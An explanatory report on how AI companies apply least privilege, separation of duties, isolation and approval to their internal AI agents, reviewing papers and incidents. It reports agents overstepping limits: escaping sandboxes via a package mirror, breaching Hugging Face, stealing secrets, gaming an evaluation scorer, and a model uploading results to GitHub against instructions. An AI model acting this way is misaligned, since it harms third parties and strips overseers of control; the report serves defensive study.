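# Least privilege, separation of duties and multi-party approval for AI agents inside AI companies

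## What AI agents can reach inside an AI company, and the security principles applied to them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little prompting. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and start other programs. Companies that develop advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use agents in their own research, engineering and operations. These agents have much of the access an employee has, since an agent cannot repair a program without reading, changing and running it. To limit what can go wrong, the companies draw on controls that banks, armies and software firms developed for people: permissions limited to what the task requires, processes that nobody can complete alone, approval for sensitive steps, and records of who did what.

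*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. This definition is a little narrow for questions of access, because a publicly available model also becomes an internal agent once its developer gives it a login to company systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses a broader notion, covering any use a developer makes of AI models in its own research, development and operations. It adds that internal agents may run with fewer guardrails than the versions customers get.

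### What is within reach

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the most sensitive asset on a developer's machines. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues write that internal agents may have access to model weights, safety evaluation pipelines and production codebases, and may be able to launch training runs.

An agent could do serious damage with the other assets without stealing anything. Training code and training data shape how the next model behaves, so a bad change to either, accidental or deliberate, can affect that model. Evaluation pipelines are the automated tests a company uses to judge whether a model is capable, honest or dangerous, and anyone who can edit the tests can change the results without changing the model. Computing clusters are the banks of linked processors that train and run models.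 Charnock and colleagues point out that an agent with unauthorized computing power could sustain or expand its own activity without any human knowing.

Credentials and logs are less conspicuous. A credential is a key or token that a program uses to prove it is allowed to access another system. Anyone, including an agent, who finds a carelessly stored credential gains all the access it grants. An audit log records who did what and when. It is often the only way to reconstruct an incident, so it is of little use if the agent under suspicion could have edited it.

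Agents get this access through ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. An agent that could only read the error messages might have guessed which flag was responsible, but it could not have tested this.

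### How much of the work agents do

The figures here are self-reported, nearly all by Anthropic. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this count conservative because it covers lines that went into production, the system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps, and some of the remaining code was auto-generated rather than typed by a person.

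Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from an amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. In June, Anthropic had put the typical engineer's output in the second quarter at 8 times the 2024 level. The two figures are hard to treat as a single series, because the June figure describes a typical engineer's merged code, while the filing gives an average, which a few very heavy users of agents could raise substantially. Anthropic itself warned in June that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that even the factor of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

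In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how far AI has taken over its research and development. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that the index's scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the index on internal work records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The results therefore depend on how those records are interpreted and are less exact than a count.

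About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, which is roughly 370 decisions a second. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 16,000 people working full-time for a month.

These figures all measure work. For security, the number that matters is how many of the 30,000 agents could read model weights, change an evaluation or start a training run, and the figures don't include it. An agent that writes three lines a week in the training code is a bigger worry than one that writes a thousand lines a day for an internal dashboard.

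### Where the principles come from

Suppose a firm pays its suppliers through a computer system. One clerk enters each payment and another releases it, so neither can send money alone. This combines separation of duties with multi-party approval. Neither clerk needs the payroll files, so under least privilege neither has access to them. Most of what follows applies these principles to AI agents.

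*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out eight design principles for secure systems and gave two of the underlying rules their standard form. One is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Under this rule, a clerk who enters payments can open the supplier list and the entry form, and nothing else. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the rule mainly on the grounds that it limits the damage a program can do by accident. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Because the rule does not depend on anyone's motives, it can be applied to AI agents without settling whether they have motives or what those motives are.

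Their principle of separation of privilege holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people or programs can keep the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. In the firm's payment system, the equivalent would be a rule that two managers must approve any release above a certain sum. A technical rule that allows an action only after two or more separate parties approve it is now called multi-party authorization.

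Separation of duties applies to a whole process, unlike separation of privilege, which applies to a single lock. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems mostly guard against disclosure, while businesses worry more about fraud and error. Accountants had long dealt with fraud and error by splitting a transaction among several people. A purchase, for example, has four steps: authorizing the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice and authorizing payment. An employee who performs all four can pay for goods that never existed. If different people perform the steps, a false entry has to match records that someone else keeps.

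Clark and Wilson turned this into rules that a computer could enforce. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone must certify that the list keeps the duties apart. Whoever certifies a program may not also run it. Every program that changes the protected data must write enough to an append-only log for a reader to reconstruct the operation. They acknowledged that two clerks who agree to cheat defeat the scheme. As one remedy, they suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that someone planning fraud cannot count on an accomplice being assigned the step they need.

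Least privilege, separation of duties and dual authorization all appear in Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls that federal agencies work from and many companies borrow. Least privilege is AC-6 and separation of duties is AC-5, both in the access control family. Dual authorization is an enhancement of AC-3, the general control on enforcing access, and requires two authorized individuals to approve the commands or actions that an organization has designated. AC-6 covers users and processes acting on their behalf, so it readily applies to AI agents. But AC-5 and dual authorization refer to individuals, by which the drafters meant people, and the catalogue leaves open whether an AI model may count as one of the two approvers.

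### Insiders and outsiders

Computer security treats strangers and staff very differently. Buck Shlegeris argued in 2025 that this difference is central to the problem of internal agents. He heads Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on safeguards for AI systems their developers cannot fully trust.

Security against outsiders relies on fixed, automated limits. A Facebook user must not be able to open a stranger's private messages by typing something into a new post, and a customer renting a machine from Amazon's cloud service must not be able to run code that reaches another customer's storage. There are too many users for employees to examine each attempt, so the designers try to build a system that stays safe whatever the user does. This is possible because users need only a narrow set of functions.

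Engineers at the same companies need far more access than users do. They administer the machines that hold user data and write the code that enforces the limits on everyone else, so a malicious engineer could misuse administrator powers or insert harmful code. Companies respond with code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes live, and with multi-party authorization for sensitive commands. Both take human labor, but they are practical because there are few engineers compared with users, and because the company can dismiss or prosecute any engineer it catches, which leaves them few chances to probe the defenses.

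The boundary between insider and outsider security is not sharp. Security staff also investigate odd behavior by outsiders, and much of insider security consists of building safe, pre-approved commands so that engineers seldom need raw access. But Shlegeris's argument about AI depends only on the two extremes. He expects agents that do an engineer's job to need an engineer's broad and fine-grained access, which is what makes insiders hard to guard against. He also expects them to outnumber the people watching them, which is what makes outsiders hard to guard against. He complained that security staff at AI companies tended to picture agents as outsiders working through small, carefully locked-down systems. He said he was unsure that agents need such broad access, and much of the case for least privilege depends on how much they need.

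Existing controls on employees can cover AI agents as long as employees read what their agents produce. The argument for relying on these controls is that an agent is a tool, like a script, and the employee who starts it remains answerable for the result. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading all of their agents' output would take even the company's non-technical employees half of their working week. Holding employees answerable for work that nobody has read is a weak safeguard, and it gets weaker as more of the work moves to the level at which AI leads.

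### How agents differ from human insiders

The obvious difference between agents and employees is their number. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Including agents that run in the background with no one in the session would presumably raise the ratio.

An agent's speed adds to the risk of giving it access. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Ordinary office procedures are safe partly because people work slowly. If a careless employee starts deleting the wrong records, a colleague usually notices after a few are gone, but an agent may have finished by then. Someone who reads the log the next morning can learn what happened but can't prevent it.

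Thousands of agents may run on the same weights, and this similarity affects separation of duties most directly. Two clerks can check each other well because they have separate interests and memories, and because proposing a fraud to a colleague is itself dangerous. Two copies of one model lack these safeguards. They share the model's blind spots, and a misleading text that fools one will probably fool the other. They can also make the same bad choice without communicating, so the check can fail without the kind of conspiracy that worried Clark and Wilson. A firm that dismisses one reckless programmer in a hundred loses 1% of its team, but if one of a hundred identical agents misbehaves, they may all have the same fault and need the same remedy.

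An agent also does not face dismissal, a lawsuit or prison in the way an employee does. Insider security relies on these penalties more than one would gather from its manuals. Requiring a second signature, for example, works partly because the first signatory knows the consequences of being caught. A company can shut an agent down or retrain the model, but it would be rash to assume that this prospect deters the model as it would a person.

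Some differences between agents and employees favor the company. It can record every command an agent issues, which few employees would tolerate, and it can test the same model in thousands of trial situations before giving it any access. An employee who had to request permission separately for each of a thousand database entries would resign or find a way around the rule. For an agent, these requests take some time and computing power, so a company could give agents far narrower permissions than it could give staff.

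### How an agent comes to do harm

A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such an agent might sabotage its assigned work or evade oversight. Stix and colleagues worry that a system could hide its aims and gradually gather access and resources through the research the company assigns it. A more mundane problem is overreach, in which an agent pursues its task but goes beyond what anyone authorized. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into the production systems of three outside organizations. Network isolation had failed, and the test machines had live internet access that they should not have had.

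In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in a code library, and the agent follows it as though it were an instruction from its user. A model that behaved well in every test can go wrong solely because of what it has just read.

A malicious employee can tell an agent what to do, and the agent will obey as designed because the employee is an authorized user. If the agent's permissions are wider than the employee's, the employee gains access that the company never meant to give, and the log may show only the agent's name.

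Least privilege limits the damage in all of these cases, but approval depends on who can still be trusted. If the employee is the culprit, their approval of the agent's work doesn't count as a safeguard, and the second approver has to be someone else. After a prompt injection, the employee's judgment is sound, but the agent's account of what it is doing may be unreliable. If the model is misaligned, every copy is suspect, including any the company uses to review the others.

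## Limiting what an agent is permitted to do

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to repair a crashed evaluation script, which puts test questions to a new model and records the scores. It is easiest to run the agent under the engineer's own login, which lets it read and change whatever she can. A company that follows least privilege instead gives the agent its own login and only the rights the repair requires. The difficult part is working out those rights for every task without a person deciding each time.

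### From request to expired credential

The agent first needs an identity. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate customers rather than an account of OpenAI's own controls, advises companies to keep agents' identities separate from employees' and record whom each agent acts for. The identity covers the agent's software components, the particular running program, the task and often the session. Hundreds of agents may run on one model, so an investigator could not tell from the model's name alone which of them deleted a file. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a checklist for developers, includes a question on whether an agent has its own identity and well-scoped credentials.

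When the engineer submits her request, the system creates a task token, a digital record that ties the work to her and to the running agent and sets out its purpose and limits. The system works out which permissions the task needs, then exchanges the token for scoped credentials. Each credential works for a short time, on a named resource, for a named kind of action. For example, one might let the agent read the evaluation code for an hour. OpenAI recommends storing credentials outside the agent's context window, the text the model uses to choose its next step. This helps keep the agent from seeing a key and pasting it into a message.

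An agent can misuse a valid credential, so a policy engine checks each of its actions. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes this engine as software outside the model that intercepts an action before it happens and applies fixed rules to allow it, block it or hold it until a person confirms. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier, for instance by blocking outgoing email after the agent has read data from a suspicious source. The framework also requires that agents be unable to raise their own privileges beyond limits fixed in advance. The paper's abstract calls the framework "aspirational", so the paper is evidence of what Google's security staff recommend, not of the controls Google's internal agents face.

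The credentials expire when the task ends, so any copy the agent kept is useless. If something goes wrong before then, the company has to both stop the agent and revoke its access. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking the token does not halt work already under way.

These checks have to run outside the agent. Many agents come with written instructions about what to leave alone, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that these only guide the model, and that text it reads later can override them. The paper examines four widely used open-source agents, all general-purpose assistants running on users' own machines. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. They lacked privilege separation,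 which keeps the code that enforces the rules out of reach of the code that handles untrusted material. The paper leaves out coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues regard as more tightly controlled.

### Why an agent should not inherit its user's rights

An engineer's access has to cover a year or more of varied work. She may be able to read customer records, restart servers and release code, even if she does each of these only twice a year. Suppose she gives an agent a task that requires none of this access, such as repairing a script. If the agent uses her login, anyone who influences the agent can use all her access. Díaz and colleagues note that after a successful prompt injection, the agent carries out the attacker's commands with the user's authority.

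The damage that injected text can do depends on what the agent can reach. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compares two agents that receive the same injected text. The text does little harm to an agent with narrow permissions in a tight sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials, the text could lead to stolen data or unauthorized changes.

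Employees also use judgment that a company cannot count on from an agent. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. To keep the invoices moving, it tries to renew the subscription. The company may have approved both the vendor and the amount, so a check on each could pass. But renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do, and an employee would probably have asked first.

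With a shared login, the agent's actions would also appear in the log as the engineer's, and the security team could not cut off the agent without locking her out too.

An agent's rights should not exceed its user's, and the task should narrow them further. Some agents run on a schedule and have no particular user. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes giving these agents service identities, each with its own upper limit on rights.

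### Permissions by role, by task and by action

Companies usually assign permissions by role because deciding them separately for each task an employee does would take too much time. Noyan, an independent researcher, argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can read each task and work out the permissions in well under a second.

Noyan's design has three layers. The first is a role ceiling, a fixed list of every permission that agents from a given department may hold. An engineering agent that summarizes a help page has the same ceiling as one that debugs a live system. The second layer is a classifier, a small model separate from the agent. It reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs, and it requires higher confidence to grant a dangerous permission than a harmless one. The agent has no input into the decision,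 because a deceptive agent would invent reasons for wanting every permission.

The third layer is a set of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. They target what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions in a malicious message and send secrets to its author, but removing any one of them prevents the attack. Noyan applies this to an AI company, where an agent that checks a training pipeline for a vulnerable software library might have good reason to search the web and might also have access to model weights. With both permissions, the agent could send the weights outside the company, so a rule could deny internet access to any agent that can access them.

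If *R* is the role ceiling, *T* the set the classifier predicts and *X* whatever the combination rules remove, the agent receives

(*R* ∩ *T*) − *X*,

that is, the permissions that appear in both *R* and *T*, minus those in *X*. An attacker who plants misleading text in the task description may get the classifier to grant too much. Even then, the agent gets no more than its role ceiling allows, less the forbidden combinations.

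A policy engine judges each action as it comes, so it can use what the agent has read and done since the opening request. But Díaz and colleagues concede that rules for a huge range of actions are hard to write and often miss the context. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted, or it may be data theft. One response, described by the Frontier Model Forum, is CaMeL, which turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language and tracks where every piece of data came from. A rule could then stop the agent from sending a private file to an address it found on an untrusted web page.

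Task-level limits have an advantage over action checks because an agent cannot misuse a credential the company never issued. An action check has to catch the harmful step when the agent attempts it.

### Testing task-level permissions

Noyan tested the design on 600 requests that employees of an invented software company might give to an agent. The company has six departments, and a written policy describes the work of each. One call to a language model produced the requests without access to the list of 15 permissions, and a second call labeled each request with the fewest permissions it needed. The permissions include reading the code repository, querying the database and emailing people outside the company. Each permission corresponds to a credential or safeguard that a company could put in place.

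As a check, a human expert independently labeled 60 of the requests. Agreement with the language model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.917, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.967 after the expert reviewed the disagreements alongside the model's reasons. Noyan later cited the higher figure as independent validation, but only the lower one is independent of the model's reasons.

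Making the dataset also exposed errors in the role ceilings. In the first version, 46 requests needed a permission that the department's ceiling excluded, and most were reasonable. Engineers, for example, needed to read email from outside. Noyan widened some ceilings and clarified the policy elsewhere, which brought the number down to 3. A real company that writes its ceilings from job descriptions would probably make similar mistakes and discover them only when work stopped.

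In September, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reported results for RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. The paper compared RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that received the permission list and six worked examples. In the main comparison, RoBERTa gave at least one unneeded permission on 23% of tasks and Haiku on 42%. RoBERTa denied a needed permission on 21% of tasks and Haiku on 11%.

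Raising the confidence threshold for granting a permission makes both models stricter. The table shows the trade-off. Precision is the share of grants that were correct, averaged across the permissions. To measure excess risk, Noyan scored each permission from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it is, for a total of 31 points across all 15.

| Classifier and setting | Tasks denied a needed permission | Precision | Unneeded risk points per task |
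|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, main comparison | 21% | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, strictest | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku, main comparison | 11% | 0.842 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku, loosest | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |
| Noyan's standard for real use | under 10% | at least 0.90 | none set |

Before running the experiments, Noyan committed to the standard in the last row, and no setting met it. If an agent stopped on one task in five because it lacked a permission, its users would soon ask for the old arrangement back.

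The headline result is more favorable. Compared with an agent that holds all 15 permissions, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the risk points, and the ceiling and RoBERTa together removed 84.4%. As Noyan acknowledges, this measure is flawed because it also counts permissions withheld by mistake. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline also inflates the result, since few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions. Comparing against the role ceiling is fairer, and RoBERTa removed 78.3% of the risk that remained under it. Mistaken denials can explain only a small part of that reduction, because more than three quarters of the tasks lost no permission they needed.

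Role ceilings helped least in the engineering and security departments, which kept 26 of the 31 points. Much of an AI company's internal agent work is engineering, so role ceilings alone would probably achieve little there.

Splitting broad permissions into narrower ones looks more useful than building a more powerful classifier, which might not help much. A quarter of unneeded grants were for a single permission, to read the database. That permission covers both harmless and highly confidential tables, so the classifier can't grant access to one without the other. When Noyan simulated replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks denied a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

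The combination rules added nothing in ordinary use, because the RoBERTa classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it. In three departments, the rules cut 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points under the role ceiling, but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. They had no effect in the other three departments. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair, and the other was present only because the role ceiling included it. Stopping the agent only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair should prevent most of these unnecessary blocks, but Noyan has not tested this.

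The 600 requests included no attacks, and none came from a real workplace. The same six departments appear in training and testing, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to each department rather than how to assess unfamiliar tasks. With only 100 test tasks, a measured denial rate of 21% could reflect a true rate from about 14% to 30%. The list of permissions also leaves out what an AI company has most reason to protect, such as model weights, training jobs and evaluation pipelines.

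### The rights needed for one repair

For the crashed evaluation script, such a list might contain the rights below. All of them would expire after two hours or when the agent submits its repair, whichever comes first.

| Access | The agent gets | The agent does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The evaluation code, the error log from the failed run, a few practice questions | The real test questions and answers, model weights, other teams' logs, stored credentials |
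| Write | A separate working copy of the code, a temporary folder, a draft of the proposed change | The official copy of the code, past scores, pass marks, audit logs, its own permissions |
| Network | The code repository, an internal store of approved software packages, a service that runs a small test model | The public internet, production systems, customer data |
| Compute | One ordinary processor, up to 200 questions to the test model | AI chips, training jobs, the ability to start other agents |

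The agent has to check whether its repaired script can get answers from a model, but it doesn't need access to the model's weights to do this. A separate service can load the weights, take the questions and return the answers.

OpenAI suggests judging an agent's access by the most serious outcome it can cause before someone else has to decide. Here that outcome is a bad draft and two wasted hours. OpenAI's own example, a coding agent that fixes a bug in a private repository, has the same limit. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it may not merge it into the official version.

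Permissions are not enough in this case, because the code that crashed and the code that calculates the scores may sit in the same file, and an agent that can edit one can edit the other. A small change to the scoring could make a dangerous model look safe. Permissions cannot block that change while allowing an honest repair, so someone has to read the proposed change before it takes effect.

The list could also be too short. If the fault lies in a setting on the computing cluster, the agent will find nothing wrong with the script and get stuck. Noyan describes the same problem with an agent that investigates a failure. It starts with an incident report, then needs the code, and then needs to run it. A classifier that has read only the opening request cannot predict these needs, so the company must either grant too little access and interrupt the work or grant too much from the start.

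OpenAI advises pausing the task and requesting a new decision when an agent needs more access, and never widening access silently. For example, the agent might request half an hour of access to read a cluster's settings and rerun one job with one setting changed. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adaptive least privilege" for granting permissions only when a task requires them and revoking them immediately afterward. It considers this approach promising but lists it as an open research question, partly because it is inconvenient for daily tasks.

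### How much access useful agents need

Shlegeris expected agents doing engineers' work to need engineers' broad access. One reader who shared his concern added that wherever an agent lacks access, a person has to step in and becomes the bottleneck. Companies would find it cheaper and easier to let agents do whole jobs. For example, Claude found the cause of the crashed training jobs at Anthropic by trying out settings on the cluster.

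Others who replied to Shlegeris were less convinced. They observed that human developers would also work faster with full control of the production servers and the database, but most firms refuse to grant it. Firms rely on code review, and the better-run ones keep administrators away from the logs of their own actions. Firms take these precautions mostly because they fear mistakes, which agents also make. The respondents expected firms to give agents distinct roles in the same way, and noted that agents can request access for each task. One guessed, without offering data, that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with at most 20% of the access.

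Some of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "wide". An engineer's access is wide at every moment because nobody reissues it for each task. An agent, or a series of agents, could work on just as many systems over a month while having access to only a few at a time. Shlegeris's argument is strongest for broad tasks, which may become more common. For example, it is almost impossible to tell from a request to make training runs 10% faster which systems the agent will need to access. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work from high-level prompts. Noyan argues that a small classifier can keep up with ever more capable agents because it reads the user's request and not the agent's reasoning, but that will hold only as long as requests stay specific.

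Agents with narrow permissions can also combine them. If one agent may read private data and another may send messages outside the company, neither has the full trifecta alone, but together they do if the first can pass a file to the second. Noyan's rules apply to one agent's permissions at a time, so they would not cover this case.

The evidence so far shows only that short office requests need far fewer permissions than the role allows, and that an inexpensive classifier can identify most of the permissions needed. It is unknown whether the same is true of research engineering, and neither side of the dispute has produced figures comparing the permissions internal agents use with those they hold. A company could collect these figures without interrupting anyone by using the observe-only mode in Noyan's design. In this mode, the agent keeps every permission its role allows while the system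 works out the narrower set and records each action that falls outside it. Some of those actions would be for convenience, but the rest would show which tasks need an engineer's access.

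## Isolating the machines and networks agents run on

The agent that repairs the evaluation script is allowed to install software from an internal store of approved packages, but not to use the public internet. In the summer of 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI had similar permissions, and they reached the internet through the package store. Permissions depend on software to enforce them, and if that software is flawed or misconfigured, an agent that can run its own code may be able to do far more than its permissions allow. Isolation adds a second barrier by limiting what a program can reach on its machine and over the network, whatever credentials it holds.

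### What each layer depends on

Every operating system keeps programs apart to some extent. Each running program, or process, has its own memory, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which files and devices the process may use. This works as long as the kernel has no exploitable flaw and the process lacks administrator rights.

A container gives a group of processes what looks like its own machine, with separate files and a separate network connection. Containers use few resources and start quickly, so a company can give each of thousands of agents a fresh one. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can break out to the host machine and from there into the other containers.

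A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. Hypervisors do less than kernels, which leaves fewer places for flaws, but they are not free of them.

None of this stops a program from sending data over a connection it is allowed to use. For that, a company needs egress control, which limits what data may leave a network, where it may go or how fast (speed limits matter mostly for model weights, which are very large files). Usually a firewall blocks outgoing connections to any destination that isn't on an approved list. The firewall should run outside the agent's machine, since an agent in control of the machine could rewrite any rule stored there. The agent can also get around the list if an approved destination forwards requests,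 because it can then reach anything that destination can.

An engineering agent can hardly work without software packages, and many tasks require web pages, so companies set up brokered services that fetch this material from the internet on the agent's behalf. A package mirror, also called a package proxy, supplies software, and a web cache supplies pages under centrally set rules. The broker has to reach the internet, and hundreds of agents may share it. A flaw in the broker can let an agent bypass the container, the virtual machine and the firewall.

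OpenAI described its research environment in an August 2026 technical report. Each run got its own container, and a separate set of controls governed the network. Agents installed software through a package mirror that OpenAI hosted, and some could also read web pages through a cache. Many workloads shared the same login to the mirror.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. Each agent could run code in its sandbox, attack its assigned target and install packages. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet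 or to one another.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through the package mirror and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood. It found that the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to post messages. Least privilege could not have prevented this, because the mirror was never designed to hide one user's activity from another.

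To get out, the agents also had to exploit previously unknown flaws in the mirror, which let them send requests through it to the internet from July 8. They then found login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these tokens, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories.

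Impossible tasks drove much of this. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. The technical report gives these dates:

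| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | The mirror had crashed under the agents' traffic, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new workloads, and resumed the tests on July 7 |
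| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the mirror | Stopped the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

Responders had seen the message board in June, but in early July incident response leaders still did not know how much it mattered. The rebuild closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator control but did not change the design, so the mirror still connected the sandboxes to the outside. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

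OpenAI discovered what its agents had done 12 days after that point, and 55 days after agents first got out through the mirror. Hugging Face noticed first and announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI, worried as a customer, then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one run, they escaped from a container to its host through a publicly known kernel flaw. In another, they regained administrator control of the mirror using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of its storage. An alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool. Detection had worked this time, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, and the agents did much of the damage in the five and a half hours after the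 alert.

The account of which control failed, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate it. METR's team spent six days on site, where it concentrated on activity from July 7 to 13 and looked only briefly at earlier activity. Charnock and colleagues note that the team could not query the research model or look directly at the infrastructure data. However, OpenAI published the June 27 decision, which it probably would have left out if it were trying to flatter itself.

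### Failures in outside test environments

In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models did not have to escape their environment to reach the internet, because the outside organization running it had left access open by mistake. The models were attempting cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. In one exercise, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

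Anthropic started its investigation only after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests. The company writes that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. That is fair for its own machines, but it had supplied models with their cyber safeguards off and relied largely on the configuration of a third party's sandbox as the single layer of defense.

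Five days later, on August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so there was no network barrier to fail.

These cases are probably not exceptional. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The incident rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody has published how many runs went without trouble.

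### Incidents closer to ordinary work

The best-documented case outside a hacking test also comes from OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, a small number of employees used a new model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's attempt at a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, but after about an hour the model found a flaw in the sandbox.

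Earlier models had given up at the same point. OpenAI says it closed the submission quickly, but doesn't say how quickly. By then other participants had copied the method, and six later record entries cite it. The leak exposed an OpenAI training trick, which, unlike a credential, can't be revoked once people have read it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and replayed some internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught much more than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be of low severity. In one session, the model logged in, for no good reason, to other machines running under its owner's account, then tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the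 command timed out.

The agent's attempt to reach the colleagues' machines failed because the owner did not have access to them. The agent could still reach everything the owner could, which is the problem with letting an agent inherit its user's rights.

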